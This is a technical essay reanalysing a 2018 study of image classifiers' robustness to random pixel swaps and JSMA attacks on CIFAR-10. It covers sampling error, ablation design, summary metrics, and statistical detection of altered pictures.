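The gap of 1.5 points is about 0.7 standard errors, well within sampling error. The attacks are not independent, because a picture near the edge of its class is probably vulnerable to several targets at once, and this makes the true uncertainty larger. Using the same pictures for both networks would make the uncertainty smaller, but calculating by how much requires the results for each picture.

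The ten pictures may also account for most of the gap. A tutorial for CleverHans, a software library of attacks, goes through the test pictures in order, and Galloway and colleagues adapted the design of their small network from the library's tutorials. If they used the same loop for JSMA, the first ten pictures are among the hundred. The number of successes on the other 90 would then be nearly equal, with 226 against WRN and 224 against CNN-L2.

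Galloway and colleagues also kept pictures that a network had mislabelled before the attack. In the CleverHans code, JSMA changes nothing if the network already outputs the target class. If the network mistakes a frog for a bird, then one of the nine attacks on that picture, the one with "bird" as its target, succeeds without changing a pixel. This puts CNN-L2 at a disadvantage because it has lower accuracy on clean pictures. If it mislabelled ten more of the hundred pictures than WRN did, it would have ten extra successful attacks counted against it, or 1.1 points, which is nearly as large as the gap between the networks. Removing such pictures would probably help CNN-L2 a little, but not enough to settle the comparison. A cleaner test would use only pictures that both networks label correctly.

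The table's average share of changed features for successful attacks appears to count every failure as zero, which would make it too low. With a 2% limit, the table gives 0.51% for successful attacks on WRN and 1.3% for all attacks. If the 58% of attacks that succeeded really averaged 0.51% and the rest used up the limit, the overall average would be only about 1.1%. Counting failures as zero fits the figures much better. The true average for successes would then be 0.51% divided by the success rate, or about 27 features rather than 16. For the 100-picture runs, the same correction gives about 15 features for each network.

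A picture counts as wrong if the attack succeeds on any of its nine targets, and the 256 successes could be spread over as few as 29 pictures or all 100. The 28.4% success rate therefore does not imply that WRN would keep 71.6% accuracy under JSMA. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a variant that measures this accuracy more directly. At each step it considers every class and both brightening and darkening, and it stops as soon as the network no longer gives the true label.

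Carlini and Wagner doubt that counting each colour channel separately, as JSMA does, sets a meaningful limit for an attacker. They report results under both counts when comparing their attack with JSMA.

At these small sizes, the two L0 tests do not clearly agree. Below the 11% crossover, WRN was ahead under random swaps, while JSMA shows a tie or a slight lead for CNN-L2 at limits of 1–5%. Some of WRN's lead under swaps reflects its higher clean accuracy, and a targeted success rate measures something different from accuracy. The 2018 data therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from choosing features by saliency.

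### What random placement leaves unequal

Swaps still change low-contrast photographs less than high-contrast ones, so a different test set could change the ranking if one model handles low contrast better and the other handles high contrast better. Contrast also varies within a photograph, so a bright pixel stands out more in a clear sky than among leaves.

Random placement alters objects and backgrounds at the same rate, but objects come in different sizes. If a frog fills 300 of the 1,024 pixels and a distant bird fills 60, altering 11% of the features changes about 99 of the frog's 900 features and 20 of the bird's 180, leaving about 800 and 160 intact. If one model recognises the bird by its outline and another by the sky around it, the second has far more intact features to use, so its higher score would be little evidence of how well it recognises birds.

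A model that relies on very few features can look robust when the swap fraction is small. If its label depends on just five features, a random selection of 5% misses all of them about 77% of the time, because $0.95^5\approx0.77$. At 26%, the chance falls to about 22%. JSMA would probably find those five features quickly. A random test counts such weaknesses only as often as random selection hits them, which is reasonable for measuring robustness to dead pixels but misleading for measuring robustness to an attacker.

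The most important difference for the 2018 comparison may be in the 8 × 8 filters of CNN-L2's first layer. Galloway and colleagues found that weight decay made these filters smoother and set some unneeded ones to zero. A smooth filter averages neighbouring values, so isolated errors tend to cancel.

By a rough calculation, swapping 11% of the features in a picture with a standard deviation of 0.25 produces a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.11 at a typical position. Averaging over 64 positions in one colour channel reduces this to about 0.014. Averaging over nine, the size of the 3 × 3 filters at the start of a standard WideResNet, reduces it only to about 0.038. Real filters do more than average, and a deep network can smooth in later layers, so these figures show only how a large smooth filter could help.

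Swapping pixels lowers a picture's contrast, and smoothing does not restore it. On average, each swapped value equals the mean $\mu$ of the values it could have come from. After enough smoothing, a picture with swap fraction $s$ therefore looks roughly like $(1-s)x+s\mu$, where $x$ is the original value. At a swap fraction of 26%, smoothing removes most of the speckle, but the picture keeps only about three-quarters of its contrast.

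Comparing the small network with and without weight decay partly tests the smoothing explanation. Both versions have the same filter size, but the filters are rougher without weight decay. Galloway and colleagues report that weight decay improved accuracy under swapping, which fits the explanation but does not prove it, because weight decay also changes the other layers.

Whether smoothing counts as an unfair advantage depends on the purpose of the test. If the concern is a camera with dead pixels, smoothing provides the robustness the user needs. It is weaker evidence that a network recognises objects better in general, because random single-feature swaps produce fine-grained noise that a smooth filter removes well. A tester can check how much the ranking depends on smoothing by swapping whole 4 × 4 blocks of pixels, which a small filter cannot average away so easily. The tester can also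 apply the same light blur to every scrambled picture before either network classifies it. If WRN then catches up, much of CNN-L2's lead probably came from smoothing.

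## Running the sweep and reading the accuracy curves

A light blur might let WRN catch up with CNN-L2 at one swap fraction but not at another. To find out, a tester runs a sweep, measuring the accuracy of both networks on the same scrambled pictures over a range of swap fractions. Plotting accuracy against swap fraction gives one curve per network, and the curves can cross.

### The procedure

The pseudocode below records whether each model classifies each test picture correctly in every run and at every swap fraction. It swaps single features, which can move between colour channels.

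```
grid = 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15,
       0.20, 0.26, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70, 0.85, 1

for each run r and test picture i, with values x:
    order = the 3,072 positions in a random order
    for each s in grid:
        P = the first round(3072 * s) positions in order
        y = copy of x
        y[P] = x[P] in a random order
        for each model m:
            right[m, r, i, s] = 1 if m labels y correctly, else 0
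```

The loop over models is innermost, so every model classifies the same scrambled picture. The program draws the order of positions once per picture and run, so the positions selected at 8% include all those selected at 5%. This makes the curve less jagged than a fresh draw at every fraction would.

The tester should fix the set of test pictures before starting the sweep. CIFAR-10 has a standard test set of 10,000 pictures, and the tester should use other pictures to choose both models' training settings. Pictures that a model mislabels even before any pixels are swapped should stay in the test set, because removing them separately for each model would give each model a different test set, and the comparison would no longer be paired.

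The grid needs more points at the low end, where accuracy often falls fastest. In the 2018 test the rankings changed at about 5% and 11%, and both changes would have fallen between the first two points of a grid of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With 14 fractions and three runs, each model labels 420,000 pictures. A single run of a 20-step PGD attack at 14 sizes requires 2.8 million gradient calculations, each of which takes more compute than labeling a picture.

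Both ends of the curve help catch mistakes. At a fraction of 0, each model should reproduce its known clean accuracy. At 1, the objects are gone and accuracy should be close to 10%, though it can stay somewhat higher because a full scramble keeps the picture's overall brightness and contrast. If values stay within their colour channels, the scramble also keeps the average colour, and a mostly blue picture is more likely to show a ship than a frog.

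To locate a crossover point, the tester subtracts one curve from the other and looks for a change of sign. If the gap is $g_1$ at fraction $s_1$ and has the opposite sign, $g_2$, at the next fraction $s_2$, a straight line between them crosses zero at:

$$s^* = s_1 + (s_2 - s_1)\,\frac{|g_1|}{|g_1|+|g_2|}$$

Suppose model $B$ is 3 points behind at 8% and 2 points ahead at 11%. The estimated crossing is then 8 + 3 × 3/5 = 9.8%. Curves can cross more than once. Near the right-hand end, where both models are guessing, they may cross repeatedly by chance, so those crossings are best left out.

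### The 2018 results

Galloway and colleagues plotted four networks, averaging each curve over three runs. Their paper gives these figures in the text:

| Network | Accuracy at 26% swapped | Where CNN-L2 overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-L2 | 63.1% | – |
| WRN | 31.7% | about 11% |
| WRN-Nat | 15.4% | about 5% |
| CNN (CNN-L2 without weight decay) | on the plot only | behind throughout |

If each pair of curves crosses only once, the crossovers at 5% and 11% imply that WRN was the most accurate of the three between those points, followed by CNN-L2 and then WRN-Nat. Beyond 11%, CNN-L2 was the most accurate, followed by WRN and then WRN-Nat.

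By 26%, CNN-L2's lead over WRN had reached 31.4 points. WRN's clean accuracy is about 88%, judging by a comparison in the earlier paper by Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, so it had kept roughly 36% of that accuracy. CNN-L2's clean accuracy was lower than WRN's, so it had kept at least 72% of it.

WRN also beat WRN-Nat by 16.3 points at 26%. Both are the same WideResNet, one trained with PGD and one without, so this comparison is the experiment's most direct evidence about L-infinity training. Galloway and colleagues write in their abstract that adversarial training tends to make a model's other vulnerabilities worse, but here it made the WideResNet less vulnerable to random swaps. WRN scored lower than a different kind of network, but that doesn't suggest it would have done better without PGD training.

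Galloway and colleagues report that weight decay helped the small network most below 20% and between 40% and 90%. The often-quoted comparison at 26% falls between these ranges, where weight decay helped less, yet the small network's lead over WRN was very large there. Something other than weight decay probably accounts for much of that lead.

### Sampling error

If a model labels a share $p$ of $n$ test pictures correctly, the standard error of that share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For CNN-L2 at 26%, assuming the test used all 10,000 pictures, this gives:

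$$\sqrt{\frac{0.631 \times 0.369}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0048$$

The standard error is about 0.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of 62.2% to 64.0%. The standard error for WRN is about the same. Even if we treat the two results as unrelated samples, the standard error of the gap is 0.67 points, so sampling error can't account for a gap of 31.4 points.

Closer to a crossover the gap is small, and the tester can check it with McNemar's test, which uses only the pictures on which the models disagree. Suppose model $A$ alone is right on 900 of 10,000 pictures and model $B$ alone on 1,020. The test divides the difference by the square root of the sum:

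$$z = \frac{1{,}020 - 900}{\sqrt{1{,}020+900}} \approx 2.7$$

A value this large would be unusual if the models were equally accurate (p ≈ 0.006). The tester should choose the fraction for this test in advance, because picking the widest of 14 gaps afterwards exaggerates the difference.

Repeating the sweep with new scrambles helps less than it may seem to, because the photographs stay the same. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model labels picture $i$ correctly, over all possible scrambles at a given fraction. With $R$ runs, the variance of the average accuracy is:

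$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{1}{R}\,\text{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)\right]$$

The first term comes from the choice of photographs and the second from the scrambling. For a model at 63.1%, the two add up to 0.233 inside the brackets when $R$ is 1, which gives a single run a standard error of 0.48 points. If the scrambling contributes 0.10 of that 0.233, three runs reduce the standard error to 0.41 points, and more runs can't reduce it below 0.36.

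Galloway and colleagues report that "variance was very low" between runs, although the swaps were random and they didn't fix the seed. With 10,000 pictures, the standard deviation between runs on the same network can't exceed 0.5 points at any accuracy, and under the assumption above it would be about 0.3. A fragile network would give equally steady results, so the low variance shows only that the test set was large enough.

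### One trained network or several

The runs were probably repeated scrambles of the same trained networks. Galloway and colleagues mention the seed in connection with the attack, and they had two released copies of the PGD-trained WideResNet, "public" and "secret", rather than three. Repeated scrambles don't measure the variation from retraining a network from a different random start, which would produce a somewhat different curve.

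The public and secret copies come from independent training runs, and Galloway and colleagues found their curves almost identical under L-infinity gradient-sign attacks. Accuracy on scrambled pictures could differ more between the copies, because PGD training pushes both towards good accuracy under L-infinity attacks but doesn't control accuracy on scrambled pictures.

If retraining changes swap accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap between one network of each type has a standard error of about 2.8 points from this source alone. Averaging over three networks of each type reduces it to 1.6 points. Either standard error is small enough to support a gap of 31.4 points, but too large to support a claim that one type leads by 2 points.

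*CIFAR10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) provides the code for such a check. It has one seed for the initial parameters and another for the order of the training pictures, so anyone with the computing time can train more copies of WRN. The small network takes much less computing time to retrain.

The crossover point inherits all these errors. Between 11% and 26%, the gap between CNN-L2 and WRN grew from zero to 31.4 points, or about 2.1 points for each additional percentage point of features swapped. A sampling error of 0.7 points in the gap, the most that 10,000 pictures would normally produce, moves the crossover by about 0.3 percentage points. A 5-point change caused by different training would move it by about 2.4, from 11% to perhaps 8.6% or 13.4%. (The slope near the crossover may differ from this average, so these are rough figures.)

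A tester can use the bootstrap to estimate an interval for a crossover. Each repetition draws 10,000 images from the test set with replacement, then recalculates both curves and their crossover. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the crossovers gives the interval. If there are several trained networks of each type, each repetition should resample those too.

### CNN-L2 probably had PGD training too

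According to the training description, both versions of the small network, CNN-L2 and CNN, had adversarial training, and CNN-L2 also had weight decay. The title *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* suggests instead that each network had only one of the two. Galloway and colleagues trained the small network for 250 epochs, or passes through the training pictures. They delayed adversarial training until after the first 50 so that the network could first learn enough to produce useful adversarial examples. For the other 200 epochs they used seven PGD steps of size 2 with a bound of 8, both out of 255, the same settings as for WRN.

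CNN and CNN-L2 almost certainly both had PGD training, but one sentence in the paper leaves some doubt. It says that adversarial training was used "when indicated", for example by a label giving the PGD settings, and neither name has such a label. However, the abstract says that the two approaches can be combined in one small model that withstands several white-box attacks, and the discussion attributes the rough texture of CNN's filters to training on PGD examples. The released code could confirm that both networks were trained this way.

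WRN was also trained with weight decay. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists a value of 0.0002 for the Madry recipe, compared with 0.001 for CNN-L2. The 2018 result can't show that weight decay is better than adversarial training, because both networks had both treatments, in different strengths and on very different architectures.

Even the ratio of five between the two values means little. Some programs apply the weight decay setting to the squared length of the weights and others to half of it, which alone makes a factor of two. Normalisation matters more. Galloway and colleagues argue that weight decay works by shrinking the logits. In a four-layer network without biases (constants added in each layer), for example, halving every weight divides the logits by 16. But they assume that the network has no batch normalisation, a step that rescales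 a layer's outputs to a standard range. WideResNets normally have this step, and halving the weights before it changes almost nothing because the rescaling undoes it, so the explanation for CNN-L2 doesn't apply to WRN.

### What else differed

The small network has only four layers:

| Layer | Filter size | Channels in and out | Stride | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 8 × 8 | 3 → 32 | 2 | 6,144 |
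| Convolution 2 | 6 × 6 | 32 → 64 | 2 | 73,728 |
| Convolution 3 | 5 × 5 | 64 → 64 | 1 | 102,400 |
| Output | 1 × 1 | 256 → 10 | – | 2,560 |

The network has 184,832 parameters, which the paper rounds to 184,800. With a stride of 2, the filter moves two pixels at a time, so the first layer reduces the 32 × 32 picture to a 16 × 16 grid. The network has no batch normalisation, pooling or biases. WRN has 32 layers and about 46 million parameters, going by the paper's figure that the smaller network has 0.4% as many.

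The missing biases could matter in this test. Without them, scaling down the whole input scales down all the logits by the same factor and leaves the label unchanged. The contrast loss that remains once the speckle is smoothed away is a similar change. If the first layer's filters respond to differences between values and ignore a uniform background, as edge detectors do, the small network should lose little from this fading. WRN may not share this property, since batch normalisation usually includes learned constants. This is a deduction from the architecture, which the 2018 experiment doesn't test.

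The training also differed. Galloway and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, label smoothing (slightly softened target labels) and no data augmentation apart from PGD, whereas training a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 usually includes random crops and mirror images. They gave the small network 32 first-layer filters because that was roughly the largest number at which regularisation could still keep it from memorising training pictures. In their introduction they describe tuning the network to beat the defence at medium to large L0 perturbations, although they later say that they took no specific action for L0 attacks. They used WRN as released, so only the small network was tuned.

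Some of these details can greatly affect robustness. Pang and colleagues varied them one at a time in PGD-trained networks and measured accuracy under L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10. A slight change in weight decay could lower accuracy by more than 7 points. Switching from the usual optimiser, gradient descent with momentum, to Adam lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 53.6% to 48.9%. On a WideResNet, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered accuracy from 56.6% to 50.2%, and adjusting the learning rate reversed most of that drop. Label smoothing raised accuracy by about a point at most.

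None of these effects is close to 31.4 points, but they concern a different kind of perturbation, and several could add up. They are also easily large enough to change where two accuracy curves cross.

### An ablation that would separate the causes

An ablation changes one ingredient at a time to see which of them produces a result. For PGD and weight decay on two architectures, a complete design has eight cells. The 2018 networks fill four, assuming that WRN-Nat had the same weight decay as WRN:

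| | Neither | Weight decay only | PGD only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | missing | missing | CNN | CNN-L2 |
| WideResNet | missing | WRN-Nat | missing | WRN |

Only the paper's comparison of CNN with CNN-L2 isolates weight decay, and both are small networks trained with PGD. The two missing small networks, one with weight decay only and one with neither weight decay nor PGD training, are the obvious ones to train first because they need little compute. If the network with weight decay only also scores about 63% at a swap fraction of 26%, PGD training contributes little to CNN-L2's result. If the network with neither comes close to that score, most of CNN-L2's advantage comes from the architecture or the rest of the training recipe.

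The effect of weight decay may also depend on whether PGD is present. To check, the tester subtracts "neither" from "weight decay only", subtracts "PGD only" from "both", and compares the two differences. If weight decay adds 12 points without PGD and 3 points with it, a single figure for the effect of weight decay would be misleading.

The tester can't simply raise weight decay on the WideResNet until it matches the small network. When Galloway, Taylor and Moussa retrained the WideResNet with 10 to 100 times the original weight decay, test accuracy never exceeded 30%. A smaller increase is feasible. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* reports that the best value in a search over settings for a PGD-trained 28-layer WideResNet was 0.00089, about four and a half times the one in the Madry recipe. Values of 0, 0.0002 and 0.0009 would make a reasonable range.

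The next step is to change the architecture one piece at a time, starting with the first layer to test the smoothing explanation. Replacing CNN-L2's 8 × 8 first-layer filters with 3 × 3 ones removes only 5,280 parameters, less than 3% of the total. The reverse experiment gives WRN 8 × 8 filters in its first layer, with a stride of 2. If CNN-L2's lead shrinks in the first case and WRN improves in the second, the filters explain a good part of the result. Batch normalisation, biases, data augmentation and the optimiser can then be tested in the same way.

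Depth and size are harder to separate, since removing layers also removes parameters unless the remaining layers are made wider. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. It is an open question whether the same holds for random swaps, and testing several widths at constant depth could answer it. With three training seeds per cell, the eight-cell design alone requires 24 networks, 12 of them small.

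### Reducing a curve to one number

A table of results often has room for only one figure per model, and the choice of figure can decide the winner. Here are three invented models:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 80% | 55% |
| Accuracy at 10% swapped | **80%** | 74% | 53% |
| Accuracy at 25% swapped | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy at 50% swapped | 15% | 30% | 38% |
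| Accuracy at 100% swapped | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Area under the curve | 30.9% | **39.0%** | 36.1% |
| Share of clean accuracy kept at 25% | 42% | 75% | **91%** |

The area under each curve, calculated by joining its five points with straight lines, equals the average accuracy over swap fractions from 0 to 1. Model A has the highest accuracy at 10%, B has the largest area, and C keeps the largest share of its clean accuracy, so any of the three could appear the most robust, depending on the measure.

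Accuracy at a single fraction is the easiest figure to understand, and the right one when the tester knows how much damage to expect. But someone comparing models can choose the fraction after seeing the curves, and that choice can change which model ranks higher. For example, CNN-L2 is twice as accurate as WRN at 26% but less accurate at 5%.

The area under the curve avoids that choice but depends on where the sweep stops. Half of the full range lies above 50%, where pictures are hard to recognise and few applications operate. If the sweep ends at 25%, models A and B tie at an average of 71%, and if it ends at 10%, A has the higher average. Galloway and colleagues suggest that, depending on the application, practitioners may want the model with the greatest area under its curves across several kinds of perturbation, but that only the worst case matters for security.

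The share of clean accuracy kept favours models with low clean accuracy. A program that answers "frog" to everything has an accuracy of 10% at every swap fraction, so it keeps 100% of its clean accuracy. Subtracting the 10% due to guessing from both the clean accuracy and the accuracy after swapping helps somewhat. The shares at a swap fraction of 25% become 35%, 71% and 89%, and the frog program no longer gets a score because its clean accuracy is no better than chance. Model C still has the highest share, though B labels more pictures correctly at that fraction.

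A gentle slope has the same weakness. Galloway and colleagues recommend describing how steeply accuracy falls, but they also found that, among their small models, those that fitted clean data worse lost accuracy more gradually under PGD. Any report of a slope or a kept share should therefore include clean accuracy next to it.

When the likely damage varies, a weighted average is more useful than the plain area. The tester weights the accuracy at each level of damage by an estimate of how often that level will occur. Suppose that nine pictures in ten are intact and the other has a quarter of its features scrambled. Model A then averages 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5%, compared with 78% for B and 54.5% for C. Model B would score higher than A only if more than three pictures in seven were damaged that badly.

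## Whether the altered images can be detected, and when that matters

The weighted average assumes that the classifier receives and labels every damaged picture. But a person may spot the speckle and discard the picture first, or a program may reject or clean it. People and programs detect different signs, so one may easily detect a change that the other misses.

### What people notice

Galloway and colleagues write that people can detect the noise fairly easily when they see the scrambled picture next to the original, and that the picture as a whole "remains interpretable". They base this on sample pictures, not a study with viewers. The noise is also easiest to detect side by side. Someone checking a camera's output has no original for comparison and might mistake light speckle for ordinary sensor noise.

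A better test would show people pictures one at a time, half of them scrambled, and ask whether each is intact. Guessing gives an average score of 50%, with a standard error of 3.5 points over 200 pictures, so a score of 60% would be good evidence that people can sometimes tell the difference.

For comparing classifiers, asking people what the picture shows is more useful than asking whether it was altered. CNN-L2's 63.1% accuracy at a swap fraction of 26% is close to the limit if people can name the object in only 70% of those pictures, but if they can name it in 98%, even CNN-L2, the better network, misses many objects that people can still recognize. The 2018 paper has no human baseline.

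### What swapping does to the statistics

Galloway and colleagues also suggest that swapping may be "less detectable than JSMA by some statistical methods" because it doesn't change the data distribution globally, but they didn't test this with a detector. JSMA can introduce maximum values that weren't in the original image, which swapping can't do.

Here is a small patch from one colour channel, dark at the top and bright at the bottom. The second version swaps two pairs of values, and the third overwrites the same four positions with 0s and 1s.

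```
original             two swaps            four replacements
0.2 0.2 0.3 0.3      0.2 0.8 0.3 0.3      0.2 1.0 0.3 0.3
0.2 0.3 0.3 0.4      0.2 0.3 0.6 0.4      0.2 0.3 1.0 0.4
0.6 0.7 0.7 0.7      0.3 0.7 0.7 0.7      0.0 0.7 0.7 0.7
0.7 0.7 0.8 0.8      0.7 0.7 0.2 0.8      0.7 0.7 0.0 0.8
```

| | Original | Two swaps | Four replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values outside 0.2–0.8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
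| Standard deviation | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Average difference between neighbours | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

A histogram counts how often each value occurs, so it is identical for the first two patches. A program that compares each value with its neighbours finds both kinds of damage. (The histogram of each channel stays the same only if values can't cross between channels.)

Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, used this redundancy to train networks on pictures with most of the values missing. With 90% of the values set to zero, a 110-layer network classified 81.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 93.9% for the same architecture trained and tested on complete pictures. The redundancy also helps explain why a frog is still recognisable after pixels in the picture are swapped,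 and it makes the misplaced values stand out from their neighbours.

To estimate how much they stand out, let $\rho$ be the correlation between neighbouring values in a channel. At swap fraction $s$, both members of a neighbouring pair stay in place with probability $(1-s)^2$. Otherwise, at least one of them comes from elsewhere and has roughly no relation to the other. The average squared difference between neighbours is then:

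$$2\,\text{Var}(x)\left[1-(1-s)^2\rho\right]$$

The table assumes a correlation of 0.9 and sets the clean picture to 1. In the 2018 test, JSMA changed about 2% of features on average at its 5% limit, so the table includes a 2% JSMA-style change. That row assumes that the changed positions are scattered and that the picture has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

| Change | Squared difference between neighbours |
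|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| 2% swapped | 1.4 |
| 2% set to maximum | 1.9 |
| 5% swapped | 1.9 |
| 11% swapped | 2.9 |
| 26% swapped | 5.1 |

For the same number of altered features, swapping is harder to detect. But swapping 5% disturbs the statistics of neighbouring pixels as much as JSMA does at 2%, and the 26% used in the main comparison disturbs them far more. The suggestion therefore holds for histograms, but it holds for neighbour statistics only at small swap fractions.

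### Tests on whole sets of pictures

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a set of attacked pictures differs statistically from a set of clean ones. One of their measures was the maximum mean discrepancy, which is larger when two sets differ more. They measured it on MNIST with sets of 1,000 pictures:

| Pictures compared with the training set | Maximum mean discrepancy |
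|---|---|
| Clean test pictures | 0.105 |
| Attack changing about 1 pixel | 0.100 |
| JSMA, changing about 20 pixels | 0.140 |
| Mirrored pictures | 0.306 |
| Gradient-sign attack, L-infinity limit 0.275 | 0.603 |

The two L0 attacks barely change the measure. Mirroring almost triples it, although a mirrored digit has exactly the same histogram as the original. A change that preserves the histogram can therefore still affect this test, which also depends on where the values are. Grosse and colleagues did not test random swaps, which move values differently in each picture, so their effect could be larger or smaller than that of mirroring.

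The test needed 100 JSMA pictures to detect the attack in all 200 repetitions, compared with 50 for the gradient-sign attack. It missed the one-pixel changes even with 500 pictures. It also can't identify which picture in a set was altered, so it is better suited to auditing a day's images than to accepting or rejecting each picture on arrival.

To detect single attacked pictures, Grosse and colleagues added an "outlier" class to the network and trained it to assign such pictures to that class. This caught 83.76% of JSMA pictures and more than 99% of gradient-sign ones, but they note that later work defeated the method with stronger, optimisation-based attacks.

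### Filtering out the speckle

A median filter replaces each value with the median of a small window around it. In a 3 × 3 window, the median is the fifth-largest of the nine values. Suppose a patch of sky has the values 0.50, 0.51, 0.51, 0.52, 0.52, 0.52 and 0.53, plus two misplaced values, 0.10 and 0.90. The median is 0.52, and both specks disappear from the output.

If at least five of the nine values are intact, the output must lie within the range of the intact values, however extreme the others are. If each value has an independent probability $s$ of being altered, the chance of an altered majority is:

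$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}s^k(1-s)^{9-k}$$

A smaller 2 × 2 window has two middle values. The filter used in the experiments below takes the larger one, so altering two of the four values can be enough to displace the output.

| Values altered | 3 × 3 windows with 5 or more altered | 2 × 2 windows with 2 or more altered |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.003% | 1.4% |
| 11% | 0.14% | 6.2% |
| 26% | 5.7% | 28% |
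| 50% | 50% | 69% |

At 26%, about 58 of the 1,024 windows in each channel have an altered majority. At 11%, only one or two do. Some of these windows still give a reasonable output because high and low errors can balance.

The filter works less well along edges, where the intact values vary widely. In the patch with two swaps, the 0.6 in the second row has replaced a 0.3. Only two of the nine values in its window are altered, but the window includes both dark and bright areas, so the swaps raise its median from 0.3 to 0.6.

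Filtering also damages clean pictures. A straight line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine values in a 3 × 3 window, so the filter deletes it. In a 32 × 32 picture, such a line could be a deer's leg or a ship's mast. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) reports that even the 2 × 2 filter lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean pictures from 94.84% to 89.29%. On ImageNet, where the pictures were 224 pixels wide, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 65.4% with the 2 × 2 filter and to 62.1% with the 3 × 3 filter. Retraining the network on filtered pictures would probably recover some of this loss.

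### Detection by comparing two predictions

Xu and colleagues use the filter as a detector. The network classifies each picture before and after filtering, and the detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. This score runs from 0 for identical predictions to 2 for completely different ones. The detector flags any picture that scores above a threshold, which is set so that it wrongly flags about 5% of clean pictures.

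The experiments used two L0 attacks on CIFAR-10, JSMA and Carlini and Wagner's CW0. Each attack targeted either the next class in the list or the class with the lowest predicted probability.

| Attack and target | Pixels changed | Accuracy after 2 × 2 filter | Detected with 2 × 2 | Detected with 3 × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW0, next class | 1.9% | 88% | 98.1% | 75.0% |
| CW0, least likely | 2.4% | 85% | 100% | 92.9% |
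| JSMA, next class | 7.9% | 84% | 83.7% | 4.1% |
| JSMA, least likely | 9.8% | 76% | 88.5% | 7.7% |

Without the filter, accuracy on all four sets was 0%. Each detection rate comes from only about 50 pictures, so one picture changes the rate by about two percentage points, but the gap between the two filters on JSMA is much too large for that to matter.

The 3 × 3 detector fails on JSMA because its filter also changes the network's predictions on some clean pictures. The change is almost complete on roughly one clean picture in twenty, so the threshold had to be 1.94 out of 2 to keep false alarms near 5%. JSMA pictures rarely score that high, since the network is only about 40% confident in its wrong label before filtering. The larger window is therefore a worse detector, even though it removes more speckle.

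These results may not carry over to random swaps, because the score measures how much filtering changes the network's prediction, not how damaged the picture is. If the network labels a frog picture with swapped pixels correctly both before and after filtering, the score can stay low and the detector misses the alteration. This doesn't affect the label, but it makes the method unsuitable for finding faulty cameras. A program that measures differences between neighbouring pixels would detect speckle more directly, although naturally noisy or finely textured pictures could also trigger it.

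When altered images are rare, a detector's false alarms can outnumber its correct ones. Suppose 10 of 10,010 images are altered. A detector that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 10,000 raises 509 alarms, of which fewer than 2% are correct.

### Attackers who know about the detector

The results so far concern attackers who don't try to avoid detection. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detection methods they examined by designing attacks to evade them. They concluded that detection is much harder than researchers had believed.

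Xu and colleagues tested their own detector on MNIST against an attack designed with knowledge of the defence. The attack succeeded on 68% of pictures when it could change pixels without limit, but on only 1% when no pixel could change by more than 0.3. The 1% result is little evidence that the detector would stop L0 attacks, which usually change a few pixels by much more than 0.3.

The problem remains open in 2026. *GraphRectify* (2026) repeats the warning that attackers can often bypass detectors that look reliable against attacks that ignore them, and it includes detector-aware attacks in its own evaluation. *Learning to Verify* (2026) reports better results than earlier detectors against detector-aware attacks. At a 5% false alarm rate, it reports catching "a substantial portion" of successful attacks, and it detected an L2 attack less well on CIFAR-10 than on STL-10, which has larger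 images.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports consistently high scores on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets when a separate detector is trained on each attack in advance. A defender rarely knows which attack to expect, so the paper also tests a detector trained only on PGD against four other attacks. None of the five is specifically an L0 attack, except perhaps CW, which has an L0 version. High scores on these attacks are therefore weak evidence that the method would detect sparse changes, whether random or deliberate.

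### Random pixel moves as a defence

Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, protect a classifier with almost the same operation as the swap test. Their method picks a random pixel and overwrites it with another from a small square around it, normally 100 times per picture. It favours pixels outside the main object, using a rough map of the regions that influence the network's prediction, and then removes some of the noise with a wavelet filter. This is meant to disrupt the attacker's perturbation while keeping the picture recognisable to the network.

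They tested this on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, using only pictures the network had originally classified correctly. The pixel percentages below assume 299 × 299 pictures, the size given for one of their plots.

| Pixels moved | Share of picture | Clean pictures still correct | JSMA pictures correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 25.9% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 91.7% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 98.1% | 93.0% |
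| 1,000 | 1.1% | 94.7% | 87.7% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 80.3% | 67.7% |

The attacks were designed without taking the defence into account, so the last column doesn't show how well it would work against an attacker who knew about it. The results on clean pictures are more useful here. Prakash and colleagues say that moving 1% of pixels does not change the classification of a clean picture, but their table shows errors on roughly one picture in twenty at about that level. The usual setting of 0.1% has little effect on the network's accuracy, but in a CIFAR-10 picture that would be a single pixel.

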